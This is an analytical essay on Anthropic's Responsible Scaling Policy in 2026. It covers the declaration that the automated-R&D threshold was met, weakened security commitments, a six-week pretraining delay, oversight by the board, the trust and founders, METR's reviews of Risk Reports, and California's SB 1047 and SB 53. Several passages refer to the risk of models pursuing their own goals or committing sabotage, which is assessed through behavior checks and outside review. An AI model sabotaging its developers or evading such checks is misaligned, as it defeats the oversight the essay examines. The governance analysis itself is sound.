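Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed across three securities filings that Zinner compares. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

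Relying on expectations was the cautious choice. Benchmark scores describe finished models, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. Anthropic could have cited the low end of METR's range and kept waiting.

### What the old and new policies required

Declaring the threshold met created few new obligations for Anthropic, but it would have created more under version 2.2. Anthropic would have reached that version's corresponding threshold, AI R&D-5, if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35× a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000×, in one year.

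| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the acceleration | Any | Plausibly automation, in large part |
| Security of the weights | "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard", to stop theft by states | Complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects |
| Danger from the model's own goals | Anthropic expected to need a written case that it had made the risk acceptable | Systematic checks of the model's behavior and complete logs of critical AI development |
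| General promise | No training or deployment of catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No unilateral "guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced" |

The change in security matters most. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to reach a certain level of protection, but the policy now requires it to complete research projects, which it can do without reaching that level. Security of roughly that strength now appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry.

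The old requirement had gaps. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, wrote its detailed procedure for pausing only for ASL-3, and could lower its safeguards if a careless rival was close to a threshold. METR's finding also doesn't prove that Anthropic would have reached the old threshold, which used a different measure and an earlier baseline. But if it had, and Anthropic had not already rewritten its policy in February, the company would have had to choose in November 2026 between holding back, invoking the clause about rivals, and rewriting the policy during a stock offering.

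Even the obligations that remain may not apply yet. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if it concludes that a model covered by the report has crossed the threshold. The November 10 declaration was about future models. In a document dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest release, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under a literal reading of the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold without having any model that triggers the review.

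### The delay that Anthropic chose

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

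Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does not mention the RSP when he explains the delay. He writes that Anthropic decided it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had. He calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and says they show that it believes in the principles he wants Congress to put into law. Appendix A probably did not require the delay either. Its promise to wait when Anthropic is ahead applies only if the lead is significant, and Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

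Anthropic used its discretion to do more than its rules required. The delay resembles its 2023 promise to stop training until its security caught up, and six weeks is a real sacrifice in a close race. This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes choose caution even when it sets them back, but poor evidence that the policy makes them do so, since they had already removed most of the text that could have required the delay. The policy may have helped indirectly by giving Anthropic a reason to keep measuring how fast its research was speeding up. This is an inference from the timing, since Anthropic declared the threshold met in the same month.

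It is also uncertain how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. A third, who was more sympathetic to Anthropic, pointed out that it was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. The same reader said that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about as much that autumn, which would mean Anthropic gave up less by delaying.

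Other critics accept that the steps are genuine but find them far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard Anthropic holds up as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate".

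The 14-day wait applies once to each new frontier model, so it adds little total delay if Anthropic trains only a few more generations before AI can do the research by itself. Amodei himself calls the wait a small first step toward a speed limit, so the dispute is mostly about how much time safety work needs. A total delay of six weeks would help if that work needs a few more months, but would hardly matter if it needs years.

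Amodei's announcement also doesn't define the "higher standard." If pretraining begins in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met that standard or decided it had waited long enough.

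## Who can hold Anthropic to the policy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make most of the decisions under the policy. They approve each Risk Report and decide what the company will train or release in light of it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually receive the final report only after they have done so.

The policy also makes the RSO responsible for interpreting it, proposing changes to it, overseeing its resources, checking major contracts against it and receiving reports of violations. He may therefore have to judge complaints about work he approved. He and Amodei are two of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who together control most of the votes on general shareholder matters.

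### The board and the staff

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board can block them. The board approved the removal of the pause commitment in February 2026.

The board can also block a Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead with a dangerous model is Anthropic's argument that competitors' models pose much the same danger. The board and the trust must both approve such a report. No other rule in the policy lets either of them stop a model, and this one doesn't apply if management concludes that the risk is low in absolute terms, as Anthropic did for automated research in February 2026.

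*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes a safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board. The trust chose both of its members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the full board and sits on the committee that nominates directors.

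Employees can't block anything under the policy, but they see more than almost anyone outside the company. They can report suspected violations, anonymously if they prefer, to the RSO or to an executive who doesn't work under the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one director must be able to receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it says only that it "may" tell the public. In early 2026, Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy.

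In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive a fully unredacted Risk Report. All staff with regular clearance used to get one. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 people and gives the others a lightly redacted version. This is a reasonable security measure, since the company was growing quickly and some of the information was very sensitive. But Anthropic also relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

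### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own compliance

Anthropic found the four lapses it disclosed in October 2024 through its own review. It argued that finishing one round of tests three days late had made the tests better. It concluded that it needed better ways to track compliance and that its policies needed "more flexibility".

Anthropic alone found the lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk and chose the remedy, which was to allow more time between tests. That change may well have been sensible, because the old interval made teams rush. A regulator might have agreed with all of these decisions, but Anthropic would have had to persuade it first.

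Anthropic has since disclosed more serious problems, such as the eleven-month gap in its weapons classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was skeptical of Risk Reports until he saw how much Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in August 2026, some of it alarming. His praise assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst problems.

About once a year, Anthropic must also hire an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can determine whether a Risk Report came out on time and whether the trust got its briefings, but the review does not cover the quality of the report's argument. Anthropic does not promise to publish the review's findings.

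### What the trust can do

The trust has more formal independence than any other part of Anthropic's structure. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

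The trust's powers under the policy are mostly advisory. Anthropic must consult the trust about changes to the policy but can make them over its objections. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. It also promised the trust regular briefings. The trust can therefore make Anthropic show its reasoning to an outside expert, but it can reject that reasoning only when Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

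Anthropic's corporate charter gives the trust its main power, a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, who can replace a chief executive. The *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023), by lawyers who helped Anthropic design the arrangement, presents it as a way to help ensure that the company develops AI safely. The case for the trust as an enforcer is that its trustees own no shares, so they lose nothing when Anthropic delays a product, and that executives have to take seriously anyone who can replace most of the board.

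If the trustees think Anthropic is about to break the policy by releasing a model, they can't order it to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's securities filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That threat is credible against a management that repeatedly ignores the policy, but carrying it out would be a slow and drastic way to settle whether one Risk Report is good enough.

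The trust has also not always held the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before Anthropic's shares were listed. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had left one vacant, so the board had three trust directors and three others. Under the charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat, but until it did, Amodei could have had the deciding vote on a proposal to restrain him.

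### How the founders limit the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic created another special share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

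The founders can't elect the trust's directors with this share. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which vote only on limited matters. In June, before the filing, Fortune (2026) described a paper noting that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. loops found no such power in the charter before the listing and presumed it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important company decisions, but the terms for this are undisclosed too. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly what the trust can stop or how easily it can be overruled.

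An override matters because the people who could use it have a large financial stake in Anthropic. Each co-founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for November 20, which would make each co-founder's shares worth about $21 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which considerably weakens their financial motive to use an override. Still, a founder with billions of dollars in shares could see a six-month delay quite differently from a trustee with none.

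Founder control also has an advantage for safety, because public shareholders can't remove Amodei for putting caution ahead of revenue. He announced the training delay within weeks of the listing. But the arrangement offers much less protection if a founder wants to go ahead despite the risks.

Control would shift toward the trust if the founders left. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, though he considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". But Anthropic has already declared the automated R&D threshold met, with the founders still in control.

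### Outside reviewers

METR, which helped invent policies of this kind, has become Anthropic's most important outside critic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic let METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original and one of a revised version that it expected Anthropic to publish. Evidently, an outside reader can get Anthropic to revise a report.

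METR's next review was more critical. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, in the February Risk Report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found several problems:

- Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about the risk.
- It counted one missing answer as a "no".
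- It overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do this kind of research by itself, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a major field. This evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but waiting for it is a poor way to establish that a model is safe, because a dangerous model would already be in use. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version of the section, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the same verdict on it.

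Under the policy, a critical review doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. The reviewer comments on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommends ways to reduce the risk, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt the recommendations, answer the criticism or withdraw a model. It wants reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own staff, so it is relying on embarrassment to make it respond.

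The timing weakens reviews further. A Risk Report covers models that Anthropic has already deployed, inside the company or to customers. In a formal review, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Criticism can therefore arrive about five weeks after the chief executive and the RSO have made their decision. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

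The rules on who can be a reviewer are better. Reviewers need relevant expertise, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend on companies like it to survive. They can publish their disagreements and complain about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

METR worked under tighter terms in October 2026, when it studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic could veto that review, and allowed its publication with heavy redactions. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

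Anthropic compared these six people to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Like bank examiners, they can look for problems that management hasn't thought to mention. But a bank can't send its examiners home, and the regulator can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily, and METR has no authority to order it to stop anything.

### California's two bills

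A law could give someone the authority to hold Anthropic to the policy. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have given the state some of that authority, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A weaker law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
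| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat violations, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
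| Anthropic's position | Sought amendments, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed it |

Under SB 1047, a company that trained a model with $1 billion of computing power could have faced a fine of $100 million for a first serious violation. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

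Anthropic has long said that voluntary policies should lead to regulation, but in a July 2024 letter on SB 1047 it asked lawmakers to greatly narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a catastrophe instead. Lawmakers made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. There was a reasonable case for limiting the state's power, since officials with little experience of AI might have imposed bad rules. But a pause clause is also supposed to work before anyone gets hurt, and Anthropic was asking the state to give up much of its ability to enforce one.

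California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 doesn't make the RSP legally binding. Anthropic says in a footnote to the policy that it handles the requirements of such laws in "separate compliance frameworks", and it published the one for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. If Anthropic had a clear lead and broke its promise in Appendix A to delay, the attorney general could fine it for that only if the compliance framework contained the same promise. Anthropic can also revise that framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

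SB 53 may still apply indirectly to the RSP. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic could break that rule by knowingly understating a danger in a Risk Report, but not by admitting the danger and going ahead anyway.

### What shareholders can do

Now that Anthropic is a public company, its shareholders can sue if it misleads them about something important. This probably helps explain why Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had met the automated R&D threshold. Like SB 53's rule on false statements, this liability gives the company a strong reason to be truthful about its risks but doesn't require it to reduce them.

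Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its mission of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of a listed company's stock can sue to enforce this duty. At the November 20 closing price, that is about 22,500 shares, which a small group of concerned investors could easily buy.

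They would have a hard time winning. The law requires directors to balance those interests but doesn't mention the RSP. Courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have made it. Directors who read a frank Risk Report and then approved a release would probably meet that standard, even if METR had called the report inadequate.
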